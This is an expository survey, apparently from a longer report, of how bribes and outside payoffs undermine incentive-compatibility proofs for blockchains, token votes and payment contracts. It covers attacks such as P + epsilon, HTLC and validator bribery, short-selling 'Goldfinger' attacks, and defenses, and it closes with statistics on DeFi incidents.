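A briber pays existing participants to act differently. This differs from the problem Gitcoin's organisers faced, where one person could pose as many donors. Many of the guarantees behind blockchains and token votes are Nash equilibria, and their proofs compare only the payoffs that the mechanism provides. Payments from an outsider create a different game, which those proofs do not cover.

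### Promises that cost nothing

An outsider may need to pay very little to influence a game's players. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; journal version 2004) studies someone who cannot change the game's rules but can promise payments that depend on what the players do.

In one example, two users each choose between a fast line and a slow one. A user alone on the fast line gets 6, and one alone on the slow line gets 4. If they share a line, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast line or 2 on the slow one. An outsider who wants them to use different lines promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast line, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast line is now the first user's best choice whatever the second does, and the slow line is the second user's best choice whatever the first does. They end up on different lines, so neither condition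 is met and the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general formula for the cost. Let z be the outcome that the outsider wants. The price of making each player's part in z a dominant strategy is

k(z) = Σ max [u(x, others follow z) − u(z)]

Each term in the sum is the most that one player could gain by being the only one to abandon z. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain that way, so every term is zero. An outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when an outsider can bring it about without paying anything.

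A proof that honest behaviour is an equilibrium does not rule out that dishonest behaviour may also be one. If so, a briber can induce the dishonest behaviour at zero cost too.

Even Vickrey's stronger guarantee offers little protection. Anna paid Ben 1.50 to stay out of the auction, but a promise could have been enough. Suppose she promises to pay him 10 on two conditions: he stays out, and she bids less than 10. If she bids 10, Ben gains nothing whether he bids his true value of 7 or stays out. If she bids less, staying out earns him 10, which is more than he could have made in the auction. Any doubt about her bid therefore gives him a reason to stay out. Anna then bids 10, owes him nothing, and buys the item for 4 instead of 7.

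The players must believe the promise, and the outsider must be able to see what they did. Monderer and Tennenholtz also showed that free influence is not always possible when players have private information. According to *Game Implementation* (2022), finding the cheapest promises can be computationally hard if any of several outcomes would satisfy the outsider, even with two players and no budget. The paper also reports that the 2004 proof of a similar hardness result was wrong, but the price formula for a single outcome does not depend on that proof.

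### The P + epsilon example

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) applies the same idea to votes like UMA's and credits it to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Voters report whether a statement is true (1) or false (0). Those who side with the majority receive a reward P, and the rest receive nothing. Suppose the statement is false. An outsider promises to pay P + ε, slightly more than the reward, to everyone who votes 1, but only if 0 wins.

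| | You vote 0 (correct) | You vote 1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | P | P + ε |
| Most others vote 1 | 0 | P |

Without the promise, the top right entry would be 0. With it, voting 1 pays more in both rows. A voter who expects the scheme to fail votes 1 to collect the bribe, and a voter who expects it to succeed votes 1 to collect the ordinary reward. If everyone reasons this way, 1 wins and the outsider owes nothing. UMA had acknowledged that bribery could void its guarantee, but in its model the attacker had to pay for the votes.

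The outsider still needs enough money for voters to believe the offer, and can lose that money. If the reward is $10 and 40 of 100 voters take the offer while the rest vote honestly, the outsider owes a little over $400 and has not changed the result.

Buterin made the same argument about Bitcoin, whose miners then earned 25 bitcoins per block. In theory, an attacker could have moved every miner onto a rival branch by promising 25.01 bitcoins to those who mined on it, payable only if that branch lost. Buterin acknowledged that proof of work had survived despite this flaw, and suggested that there might be enough altruistic miners to make an attacker doubt that the bribe would work. But he added that if designers can rely on altruism, simpler systems also work.

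### Proofs for time-locked payments

Theorists have repeatedly tried to make hashed time-locked contracts (HTLCs) safe from bribery. In an HTLC, Bob locks up a payment that Alice can claim by publishing a secret before a deadline. If she does not, Bob can take it back. People use HTLCs to swap currencies between blockchains and to route payments through Bitcoin's Lightning network. The contracts work only if miners put Alice's claim into a block in time, and Bob can offer miners more than her fee to leave it out.

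*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) found payments on the live Bitcoin and Ethereum networks where a small bribe could have won a large sum, in one case about $2 for more than $25,000. Nobody is known to have taken these opportunities. In the paper's replacement design, Bob also deposits collateral and needs a secret of his own to get a refund. If both secrets become public, any miner may seize the payment and the collateral, so Bob loses both if he demands a refund after Alice has published her secret.

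Tsabary and colleagues proved that following the rules was incentive-compatible in a model where miners looked ahead and chose whichever transactions paid them most, including ones that seized a cheating party's money. The model did not include miners who sought private deals.

Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, called such miners passive and showed that the guarantee fails if miners are active. Suppose the payment is 10 and the collateral is 5. If everyone is honest, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets his 5 back. A miner who seizes both has 15, and can use this penalty, which was meant to deter Bob, to bribe him instead. If the miner gives Bob 6 and keeps 9, both of them are better off and Alice loses her 10.

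The first proof thus needed miners who would seize a cheat's money for profit but wouldn't make a deal to share it with him. Both assumptions were doubtful. Tsabary and colleagues noted that Bitcoin's standard software made only a basic effort to maximise miners' income. On Ethereum, Wadhwa and colleagues cite an estimate that miners with 99.9% of the computing power had joined for-profit private relay services in 2021. This shows that miners made private arrangements, though not that they used them to rob people like Alice.

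Wadhwa and colleagues' own design lets miners seize only the collateral, and destroys the payment. Bob must also reveal his secret several blocks before he can collect. If the payment is 10 and the collateral is 2, he would have to pay the miner of each of those blocks more than 2, so five blocks would use up everything he hoped to gain. Wadhwa and colleagues write on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2022) that whether honesty is best "depends on how we model the actions available to miners".

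An earlier protocol for exchanges between two traders, Alice and Bob, was claimed to be secure against every strategy open to active miners. Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, argued that this claim overlooked miners who bribe one another to hold back Alice's claim and then take Bob's collateral. The objection is weaker than it appears, because the attack works only if Bob asks for a refund, and he has good reason not to if he knows that Alice has published her secret. Awathare proposed making both traders deposit collateral and removing the miners' power to seize it.

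*Rapidash* (2025), by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, allows much more collusion. Either trader may sign binding side contracts with any group of miners that has less than all of the mining power, and the paper proves that honesty is still an equilibrium. The theorem excludes attacks on the blockchain's own consensus, and it holds only "absent external incentives". Later that year, in *Fairness in the Wild*, Chung, Masserova and colleagues acknowledged that outside bribes can undermine such an equilibrium. They designed a new protocol that protects honest traders from rational opponents with outside incentives, as long as those incentives stay below a fixed limit, which someone has to choose.

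### What it might cost to bribe validators

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) calculates that someone could make Ethereum discard a recent block by paying validators less than 0.09 ether in total, or about $334. A bribe only has to exceed the reward that a validator gives up by voting differently, which is tiny for a single vote, and Ethereum does not confiscate deposits for votes of this kind. The paper argues that the total value of validators' deposits, about $115 billion, is relevant only to long-term takeovers, though people often treat it as the amount an attacker would have to spend.

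This result comes from a model, not from events on Ethereum. It assumes that messages arrive within four seconds, that the briber is due to propose two blocks in a row, and that a certain share of validators will accept any bribe larger than the reward they lose. Under the paper's formula, a briber with almost no stake needs about 53% of the other validators to be willing, and one with 20% of the stake needs about 42%. Nobody knows how many would accept. A staking company with customers to lose might want far more than its share of $334. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues left a full game-theoretic model of this case for later work, so their figure estimates forgone rewards and does not prove what validators would do.

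They found that a lasting takeover would cost much more. To raise the largest staking group's share from 23.9% to 33%, a briber would have to persuade about 318,000 validators to leave at 9.23 ether each, or roughly 2.9 million ether in total. The briber would need a large profit from elsewhere to justify that cost.

The terms of a bribe matter as well as its size. Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, compared bribes paid for obeying the briber with bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Under the first kind, honesty is not an equilibrium, because a validator who expects the attack to fail can take the money without consequences. Under the second, honesty is an equilibrium, because a validator who expects everyone else to be honest would earn nothing by joining the attack, but every validator obeying the briber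 is also an equilibrium. In Buterin's example, the briber pays only if the attack fails, so a successful attack can cost the briber nothing.

Bribery also creates a problem for proofs that tolerate any behaviour from a minority of validators, often just under a third, and assume that the rest are honest. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) reports experiments in which one corrupt validator paid three honest ones to take a single action that the rules allowed. On a measure where 50% means the victim was treated fairly, this group scored 66.3%, compared with 58.2% for four corrupt validators. The experiments covered one attack on one protocol, but they show that a briber can add to the number of bad validators without controlling any more of them.

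The bribe money may even come from the protocol, since a hostile validator earns fees for taking part normally. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) proves, for a model with rational validators, that the adversary can spend exactly its share of the fees on bribes to censor others.

In one model, validators don't need a bribe to exclude others. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) assumes that everyone maximises profit, and shows that a public message board can be enough to organise a majority that ignores all other validators. If validators with 60% of the power exclude the other 40%, a member with 6% of the power goes from earning 6% of the rewards to earning 10%. The result requires that no single validator be too large, and that the group exclude few enough validators that users don't notice and the currency keeps its price.

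### Evidence from live systems

*Bribes to Miners* (Sun, 2022) searched Ethereum's records from January 2019 to March 2022 for ether sent to a miner shortly before that miner produced a block. Sun treated a transfer as more suspicious if the sender also had a transaction in the block. The search found 982,116 transactions involving 829 possible bribers and 150 miners. The largest transfer was 7,620 ether. Activity fell sharply after EIP-1559 took effect in August 2021.

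Sun calls these "potential" bribes and admits that they are hard to tell from other payments. Many may have been ordinary transfers, or payments for a good place in a block, which are side payments but don't influence which chain a miner chooses. The fall after August 2021 is also hard to interpret, because private relays spread among miners that year and some payments may have moved to where the search could not find them.

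Side payments to block producers are common. Chung and colleagues describe cooperation between users and miners over MEV as widespread. Token holders also sell votes openly on markets such as LobbyFi. Bribes that made validators or miners abandon the honest chain are much harder to document. Qubic's campaign against Monero comes close, since Qubic paid its miners bonuses while directing them to mine selfishly, but those miners were already in its pool.

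The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety because, as Karakostas and colleagues point out, bribery is difficult to identify when the payments are made outside the blockchain. It is still some evidence, because a bribed fork leaves public traces even if the payments do not. Naderi and Gramoli (2026) note in *STAKE* that successful double spending, in which someone spends the same coins twice, has been rare on Ethereum.

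### Making bribery more expensive

The simplest defense against bribery is to raise the reward for honesty, as UMA planned. On Ethereum, doubling validators' rewards would raise Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' estimate only from 0.09 to 0.18 ether, and the network would have to issue more currency to pay for it. They also suggest making blocks final almost immediately, so that a briber has no time to replace them.

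Penalties can raise the price of bribery further. Buterin described a vote in which the minority loses more of its deposits the closer the result is. The P + epsilon promise still works in theory, but the outsider must now offer more than the whole deposit, which few people could do credibly. Karakostas and colleagues proved that confiscating deposits, or withholding newly issued tokens, can make honesty an equilibrium again. They also warn that if a successful attack destroys the token's value, the confiscated deposit is worth little, so the most damaging attacks can be the cheapest to sustain.

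A secret ballot hinders bribery by preventing the briber from checking how people voted. UMA's ballots do not stay secret after the vote, so a briber can wait and pay then. A voting system can prevent this only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to.

Honest or inattentive participants also help protect against bribery. The P + epsilon attack fails if enough voters ignore the offer, and most Bitcoin miners may never have changed their software to look for bribes. Designers can't rely on this lasting, since Tsabary and colleagues needed only about 150 lines of code to make Bitcoin's standard software respond to such offers. But designers may still have to rely on some participants being honest. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* cites a proof that one common family of protocols cannot keep its record consistent if no validator is honest, even on a reliable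 network.

Naderi and Gramoli's design needs just over a third of its participants to be honest. Someone who receives an offer can pretend to accept, report the conspiracy and collect the conspirators' deposits, while encryption hides the betrayal until it is too late for them to react. Deposits must be large enough relative to participants' other holdings, which they could spend twice. The model assumes bribers pay out of the money they steal, so it does not cover a briber with a larger budget from another source.

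*Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) states exactly how much bribery its designs can withstand. Any one of n watchers can raise an alarm, for example when an oracle reports a false result. A design has bribery resistance σ if an alarm is certain whenever the briber's total budget is at most σ.

In the obvious design, watchers who raise the alarm share a fixed reward c, and each one who stays silent loses a penalty λ. A briber can silence everyone for n × (c + λ). Mouallem and colleagues instead give the silent watchers' penalties to those who speak up. A lone whistleblower then collects from all the others, and the cost of silencing everyone rises to

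λ × n × (n − 1)

With 100 watchers and c and λ both at $1,000, the cost rises from $200,000 to $9.9 million. There is also a proof that no design with a fixed budget and fixed penalties can make the cost grow faster than the square of the number of watchers.

The watchers must also not be able to prove their choice early, since a briber could then use one watcher's silence to persuade the next. One version of the design prevents this with trusted hardware. Another has the watchers act in turn, which doesn't need the hardware but halves the cost to the briber.

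The guarantee applies to alarms that a contract or committee can check. It works because one person is enough to raise an alarm, whereas a vote or a blockchain needs many people to stay honest at once. The guarantee also depends on the watchers being different people. If one person ran all 100 accounts, the redistributed penalties would only move money between that person's own accounts. Nobody pays a penalty when no alarm is raised, so a briber would need to offer that person only slightly more than the ordinary reward.

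## Whether a proof can cover actions and payoffs outside its model

Ford and Böhme (2019) argued in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* that an open blockchain can never rule out payoffs from outside a proof's model, such as bribes. If they are right, a proof that participants gain nothing by breaking the rules offers no real protection on such a system.

### Ford and Böhme's argument

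The argument has three premises:

1. *The system is open.* Anyone can join under an anonymous account, perhaps for a modest fee, so nobody can count on the police to find an attacker.
2. *The system is smaller than the economy around it.* Somebody outside can raise, at least briefly, as much money as the whole system is worth.
3. *The system relies on some behaviour not occurring.* Its designers assumed that nobody would do a certain thing because it loses money, and doing it would visibly break the system or make a failure more likely.

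An attacker can profit by short selling the system's coins, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. After selling the coins, the attacker takes an action the designers had ruled out. This loses money inside the system, but the coins' price falls once people notice the failure, so the attacker makes money on the short sale.

Ford and Böhme give no formula, but the condition is easy to write down. Let S be the value of the coins sold short, d the fraction by which the price falls if the attack works, q the chance that it works, and L the attacker's loss inside the system. Ignoring fees and interest, the attack pays on average when

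q × d × S > L

An attacker who has sold $100 million short and has an even chance of causing a 30% price fall has an expected gain of $15 million. Any behaviour that costs the attacker less than that is worth trying, although it would be irrational under a proof that considers only payoffs within the system. Ford and Böhme conclude that designers might as well assume participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything.

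They treat several earlier proposals as special cases. The best known is the Goldfinger attack, which Joshua Kroll, Ian Davey and Edward Felten described in 2013. In the James Bond film, Goldfinger plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own becomes more valuable. A Goldfinger attacker similarly wants to destroy a currency for reasons outside it. The attacker could be a short seller, or a government or protest group that doesn't need a market to bet in because the destruction is itself the payoff.

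### How well the premises hold

Even when software is open to anyone, the people using it may be identifiable. Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, point out that an attacker who wants ordinary money has to withdraw it through an exchange, and exchanges must identify their customers. American prosecutors found Avraham Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers, but neither the Mango case nor the relay case has produced a lasting conviction, so the law is an uncertain deterrent.

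Every cryptocurrency is smaller than the world economy, but an attacker who wants to profit by shorting one also needs people willing to take the other side of the bet. Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion*, object that the necessary financial instruments either do not exist or are not well established. This objection is weak for bitcoin and ether, which have had regulated futures for years, but stronger for small currencies, which are also the cheapest to break. Ford and Böhme had suggested that an attacker could create the market, though a new market for betting against one currency might raise suspicion and attract little money. They also expect such markets to mature as a system grows, so a system's success can make it a worthwhile target.

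The premise about reliance is hard to dispute, because a system that no behaviour could harm would already be secure against Byzantine participants and wouldn't need the assumption. But the premise puts no limit on L, so the loss could be $1,000 or $10 billion. The argument therefore shows that a large enough outside payoff would defeat the guarantee, but not that anyone can obtain one. It doesn't refute a theorem that holds while outside payoffs stay below a stated limit, like the one in *Fairness in the Wild*.

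A short sale also needs the price to fall. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) describes the evidence that double spending crashes a currency's price as weak, and Monero's price barely fell during Qubic's campaign. This makes short selling less promising, but it also weakens Nakamoto's argument that attackers would destroy their own wealth. An attacker who holds the coin loses nothing if the price doesn't fall, and an attacker who has bet against the coin can profit if it does.

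Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch and name several cases it doesn't cover. One is a closed system whose members have signed contracts and can sue one another. Another is a national currency that only identified citizens can use, because the police could find a cheat. A designer could also make a weaker assumption about rationality: that people need a reward to join but mostly behave honestly afterwards. The system's security then depends on their honesty, and the rewards only help it grow.

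### What Zhang and colleagues formalised

Zhang and colleagues turned part of the argument into theorems. They replaced the short sale with an agreement, made through a contract on another blockchain, to share the profits of double spending.

Suppose honest validators earn 10 each while the majority is honest, and a lone deviator earns nothing. If a majority attacks, its members earn 12 each and anyone left out earns 5. Without an outside agreement, honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. Now suppose validators can join an outside agreement to attack only if enough others join. If too few join, members stay honest and still earn 10. If enough join, they earn 12. Joining therefore never pays less than refusing and sometimes pays more, so honesty is weakly dominated. Everyone joining is also a strict equilibrium.

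With these payoffs, a universal attack was already an equilibrium without the agreement, because a validator who stayed honest alone would earn 5 instead of 12. The agreement only removes the risk of attacking before enough others do. The more important assumption is that an attack still pays 12, when a fall in the currency's price could reduce that to, say, 8. Zhang and colleagues concede that an attack may be irrational once participants account for such a fall. They knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered such an attack, and suggest this is because coordination is difficult and some participants may be altruistic. They also assume a second blockchain and an oracle that nobody can corrupt, which is a strong assumption because oracles have often failed.

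### Punishing attackers without harming anyone else

When an attacker reverses a payment, honest users can end up with conflicting records. Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if, at fixed prices, every such attack costs the attacker part of its investment and no honest participant loses anything. A fall in the currency's price would not qualify as the attacker's penalty, because it also hurts honest holders.

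| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share | Can a protocol guarantee this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some may be offline | Known limit | Half or more | No |
| Always online | No known limit | A third or more | No |
| Always online | Known limit | Less than two-thirds | Yes, with proof of stake |

Bitcoin belongs in the top row because it has to keep working when miners leave. Two groups with equal resources could each build a record without hearing from the other, with one group honest and the other only pretending to be cut off. A newcomer who later sees both records cannot tell which group was pretending, so any rule that punished the pretenders would punish the honest group if their roles were swapped.

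If delays have no known limit, the attacker can show different records to two groups of honest participants who cannot yet reach each other. By the time they compare records, the attacker has withdrawn and sold its deposit.

The positive result requires deposits that stay locked for longer than the worst possible delay, which might be days or weeks. Conflicting records then contain signed votes that prove the guilt of validators with at least a third of the deposits. Honest participants see the proof in time, confiscate those deposits and restart from an agreed record. An attacker with half of the deposits keeps at most

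(1/2 − 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3

of its investment. This helps to justify Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawals and its penalties for validators who go offline.

Confiscation makes L much larger. Budish had shown earlier that, without punishment afterwards, holding enough resources for an attack costs less than twice the rewards the network pays out during the attack. If a network pays $1 million an hour and an attack takes six hours, the cost is under $12 million. Ethereum resembles the protocol in the proof but is not identical to it. If it had the proved guarantee, an attack would put at least a third of its validators' $115 billion in deposits, or about $38 billion, at risk.

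These theorems exclude, by design, what the attacker gains elsewhere, whether from the reversed payment or from a short position. They therefore don't refute Ford and Böhme, but they show how large an outside payoff would have to be to make the attack profitable.

### A ledger that stops instead of changing

Leshno and colleagues define a ledger's economic security as the least an attacker must spend to make honest participants' records conflict. They find that Bitcoin's economic security is zero if anyone can rent computing power, because an attacker whose chain wins collects the same block rewards as an honest miner.

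They then designed a variant of Bitcoin called Stubborn Nakamoto, in which even an attacker with unlimited resources cannot create such a conflict. Once a block has enough others on top of it, each participant's computer waits for twice the longest possible message delay and checks whether another honest computer might have accepted a conflicting block. If it finds no sign of one, it accepts the block permanently. Otherwise it halts.

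The proof assumes that messages between honest computers always arrive within a known time. A newcomer also needs at least one honest computer that has stayed online and not halted. An attacker with most of the computing power can still stop the system, and restarting it takes outside help, because users have to agree on a new starting block based on the record of any one honest computer. Leshno and colleagues proved that no open protocol can always keep its records consistent, admit newcomers and recover from such attacks without such help.

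This design largely follows Ford and Böhme's advice, because the consistency of its records doesn't depend on what miners want. But a short seller might still profit by making it halt. Ford and Böhme include denial of service among the failures that could pay, and a halted payment system would presumably lose value. Leshno and colleagues reply that halting the system brings no direct gain comparable to defrauding a merchant, and that the attacker loses the blocks it wastes on each attempt. They acknowledge that an attacker may have bets elsewhere, and they measure only the cost of an attack because such benefits fall outside the model.

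They also suggest that attacks on Bitcoin are rare partly because its users could agree to reverse one. Ethereum's users reversed a theft from a fund called The DAO in 2016. Ethereum Classic, whose supporters reject such interventions, later suffered several double-spending attacks. This fits the explanation, but Ethereum Classic is also much smaller and so cheaper to attack.

### Moves that a player has not thought of

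Ford and Böhme's attacker has an unexpected motive, but an attacker may also have a move the designer never considered. Standard game theory assumes that every player knows every available move. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo dropped this assumption in their work on games with unawareness, as did the economist Yossi Feinberg.

Suppose Anna decides whether to put money into a lending program, and Ben then borrows from it. Their payoffs are:

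| What happens | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps her money | 0 | 0 |
| Anna lends, Ben repays | 2 | 2 |
| Anna lends, Ben gives up his collateral | 1 | 1 |
| Anna lends, Ben inflates his collateral's price | −5 | 6 |

If both know all of this, Anna expects Ben to inflate the price and keeps her money. But if Anna has never thought of price manipulation, the last row is missing from the game she has in mind. In that game Ben's best choice is to repay, so she lends. Ben then inflates the price, and she loses 5.

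An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not predict this outcome, because in the full game Anna would do better to keep her money, and in her version the manipulation does not exist. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, define a generalized Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a strategy for every version of the game that someone might believe they are playing. Here, Anna lends and Ben repays in Anna's version, while Ben manipulates the price in the full game. Each choice is the best one in its version. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium.

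Unawareness can also make a player too cautious. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, the full game has an equilibrium in which player A moves "across" because B will then move "down". If A doesn't know that B can move "down", A has no reason to expect it. Feinberg's theory also models what each player thinks the others have noticed. If Ben wrongly believed that Anna had prepared for manipulation, he might not try it.

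An incentive-compatibility proof covers only the actions and payoffs in its model, as Anna's version of the game does. She can be right that repaying is Ben's best choice in that version and still lose her money, because Ben may have actions or payoffs that it leaves out.

Anna may at least suspect that she has missed something. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), by Halpern, extends the theory to players who are aware of their own unawareness. Anna could add an unnamed move to her game and guess the probability q that Ben has one that costs her 5. She should then lend if

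2 × (1 − q) − 5 × q > 0

which means that q must be below 2/7, or about 29%. If the unknown move could cost her 50, the limit falls to about 4%. She has to guess both the probability and the loss for a move that she cannot describe. A cap on deposits would help even so, because it limits the loss whatever the move turns out to be.

The main weakness of these models is that somebody has to know the full game to write it down. They explain why Anna lent her money but would not have helped her find the missing row.

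### Leaving the attacker's actions unrestricted

Rational protocol design, a framework that Juan Garay and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids listing the attacker's actions. A designer chooses a protocol, and an attacker who has seen it responds with any program that runs in a reasonable time. The attacker may control any number of participants.

In *But Why Does It Work?* (2018), Badertscher, Garay and colleagues applied the framework to Bitcoin. They proved that no coalition of any size gains by deviating when each block earns a fixed reward and mining has a cost. The proof is consistent with the existence of selfish mining because the model keeps the puzzle's difficulty fixed, and selfish mining never becomes profitable under that assumption. A model that permits every action can therefore still fail to show that an action is profitable if it leaves out how the system will respond.

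The proof also excludes bribery and assumes that miners care about transactions only for their fees. The guarantee can fail when fees vary, but it holds if there are always enough transactions offering the highest permitted fee.

The 2018 model could not account for double spending. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (2021), added a payoff for reversing old blocks and found that the theorem still held whenever mining was profitable. Yet Ethereum Classic had suffered three majority attacks in August 2020 alone. The proof went wrong because it compared an attacker with an honest miner who could keep working for much longer. An honest miner earning $1,000 a day can match a $1 million theft by mining for another 1,000 days, but few attackers would treat the two as equal.

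In the revised model, block rewards shrink over time until mining is no longer profitable. Attacking is then the better choice if the payoff from reversing blocks is large enough, which fits what happened to Ethereum Classic. Users can defend themselves by waiting for more blocks before treating a payment as final, and the model can be used to work out how many, based on the attacker's costs and possible gains.

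The framework therefore needs no list of actions, but somebody still has to supply the payoff from a successful attack. A short seller can increase that payoff without acting on the blockchain, and a waiting time calculated from the original payoff may then be too short.

### Searching combinations of contracts

*Clockwork Finance* (2021), by Babel, Daian and colleagues, describes an automated search for actions that designers may have missed. Using formal models of several smart contracts at once, it looks for ways to order and insert transactions that would let a block producer extract money. It doesn't need attack strategies to be programmed in advance. Analyzing contracts together is useful because a contract that is safe alone may be unsafe when it interacts with another, as bZx was when it took its prices from Uniswap.

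Ten transactions can go in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion. *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025) cites a later tool, Lanturn, that uses adaptive learning to guide the search. A guided search can handle larger cases, but it may miss the most profitable sequence.

An exhaustive search covers only the contracts in its model. A search that included bZx and both of its price sources could in principle have found the trades behind the incident of 18 February 2020. A search of Mango's contracts alone would probably have missed Eisenberg's trades, some of which took place on other platforms.

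## How often the guarantees failed

Nobody appears to have counted how many mechanisms in use had a proved guarantee, and without that count nobody can calculate how often the guarantees failed. Databases of cryptocurrency thefts list incidents, but they mix broken incentives with programming errors and stolen passwords. They also omit deviations from a protocol that nobody reported as theft.

### Few protocols have a proof

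Azouvi and Hicks observed in 2019 that very few papers on new blockchain protocols included an incentive scheme and many left incentives for future work. One exception was a draft on Casper, a proof-of-stake design, in which Buterin proved that following the rules is a Nash equilibrium as long as nobody holds more than a third of the deposits.

Storage networks pay strangers to keep other people's files. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025) discuss eight storage and data networks in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* and know of no published incentive-compatibility proof for any of them. Filecoin's white paper named incentive compatibility as a goal, and Arweave's argued informally that the network's rules led to a dominant strategy.

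Crystal and colleagues then supplied a proof for a ninth network, Shelby, which Aptos Labs (Goren's employer) and Jump Crypto designed. Shelby's storage providers audit one another. If nobody checks the audit reports, the only equilibrium without randomised choices is for every provider to store nothing, audit nothing and report that everyone passed. Occasional checks on the blockchain, backed by large enough fines, make honest storage and auditing an equilibrium.

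A provider might still skip storing a piece of data and rebuild it from other providers' pieces when audited. Crystal and colleagues estimate that storing a piece for a month costs about as much as reading 2.5 pieces from others. Rebuilding it takes 10 reads, and each piece is audited more than three times a month, so cheating would cost more than 30 reads a month, compared with about 2.5 for storing the piece. The theorem assumes a trustworthy blockchain and providers who care only about Shelby's payments and their own costs.

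Shelby therefore adds one to the count of proved guarantees. The other eight add nothing, however well they work.

A claimed guarantee can also be wrong without anybody losing money. Optimistic rollups are networks that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there, where anyone can challenge them. The usual argument is that somebody will always check, because a challenger who exposes a false result earns part of the cheat's deposit. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, proved that this can fail when only one challenger collects the reward, since a cheat can challenge its own result from another account. If the cheat also sells places in the transaction queue, it can outbid every honest challenger because it pays the fee to itself, and the honest challengers are left with the cost of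 checking.

Putting challenges in random order helps, but the reward must then cover what every challenger spends on checking. If 100 challengers each spend $50 to check, and the winner spends another $100 to complete the challenge, the reward must be at least $5,100. The model has only one round, whereas deployed protocols have several. A database of thefts would include this weakness only if somebody had exploited it.

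### What the incident counts contain

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. Manipulated on-chain prices contributed to 28 of them (15%), governance attacks to three (2%), missing logic or checks in the code to 44 (24%), and stolen keys or wallets to 22 (12%). Because an incident could have more than one cause, price manipulation and governance attacks, the two kinds most relevant to incentive proofs, appeared in at most 31 incidents, or about one in six.

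Price manipulation accounts for a larger share of the flaws that survive until a contract is in use than of those found in audits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, studied 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022, and excluded those that an outside user could not exploit or that existing tools could in principle detect. Of the remaining bugs, price manipulation made up 16 of the 271 from auditing contests (6%) but 12 of the 35 from contracts already in use (34%). Accounting errors made up 27% of the first group and 9% of the second.

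One explanation is that auditors often overlook price manipulation. In three-quarters of the price manipulation cases in the contests, only one auditor reported the bug. The sample of live contracts is small, though, and includes flaws that ethical hackers reported for a reward before anyone could steal the money.

The newest dataset suggests that even "price manipulation" is often a coding error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, examined 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of $524 million. Earlier studies had often put such attacks under the single heading of price manipulation. Sorting them by cause gives:

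| What went wrong | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The contract trusted an unreliable price | 93 | 34% |
| The balances or ownership records of a trading pool became inconsistent | 101 | 37% |
| The contract's internal accounting was wrong | 54 | 20% |
| The contract lacked a safeguard when it carried out a trade or loan | 28 | 10% |

An attack on the token XDK in February 2026 belongs in the second row. The token's code removed XDK from a trading pool when people sold it, which pushed up the price. The price moved only because the code was faulty, and no theorem about traders' incentives would have covered that fault.

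Other researchers define the categories differently. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real contract flaws, classifies an attack as price manipulation if the attacker first moves a price that the victim then uses. If the contract's formula is wrong whatever the price, the flaw counts as an accounting error. A missing limit on the worst price a trade may accept also counts as an accounting error, though Wu and colleagues put it in a separate category. Percentages from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

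### Large thefts and quiet deviations

Stolen keys and compromised infrastructure account for much of the money lost recently. CertiK's *Hack3D H1 2026 Report* (2026) counts $1.32 billion in losses across 344 incidents in six months, about two and a half times the losses over more than five years from the attacks Wu and colleagues studied. Code flaws caused 204 of the 344 incidents. But compromised wallets were the most costly category, with over $444 million lost in only 33 incidents, according to The Defiant's *CertiK says H1 2026 Web3 losses topped $1.31B* (2026).

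Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that three hacks accounted for more than two-thirds of the funds stolen in 2025. The largest was the theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. Incentive theorems do not cover theft by someone who obtains the keys.

Even counts of incidents differ widely. The data company CoinGecko counted 245 incidents in the 19 months to July 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion* (2026), far fewer than CertiK found in six of those months. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports two counts for the third quarter of 2026, one of 268 incidents and one of 107. The two loss estimates were much closer, at $1.28 billion and $1.18 billion, presumably because both counts included the largest thefts.

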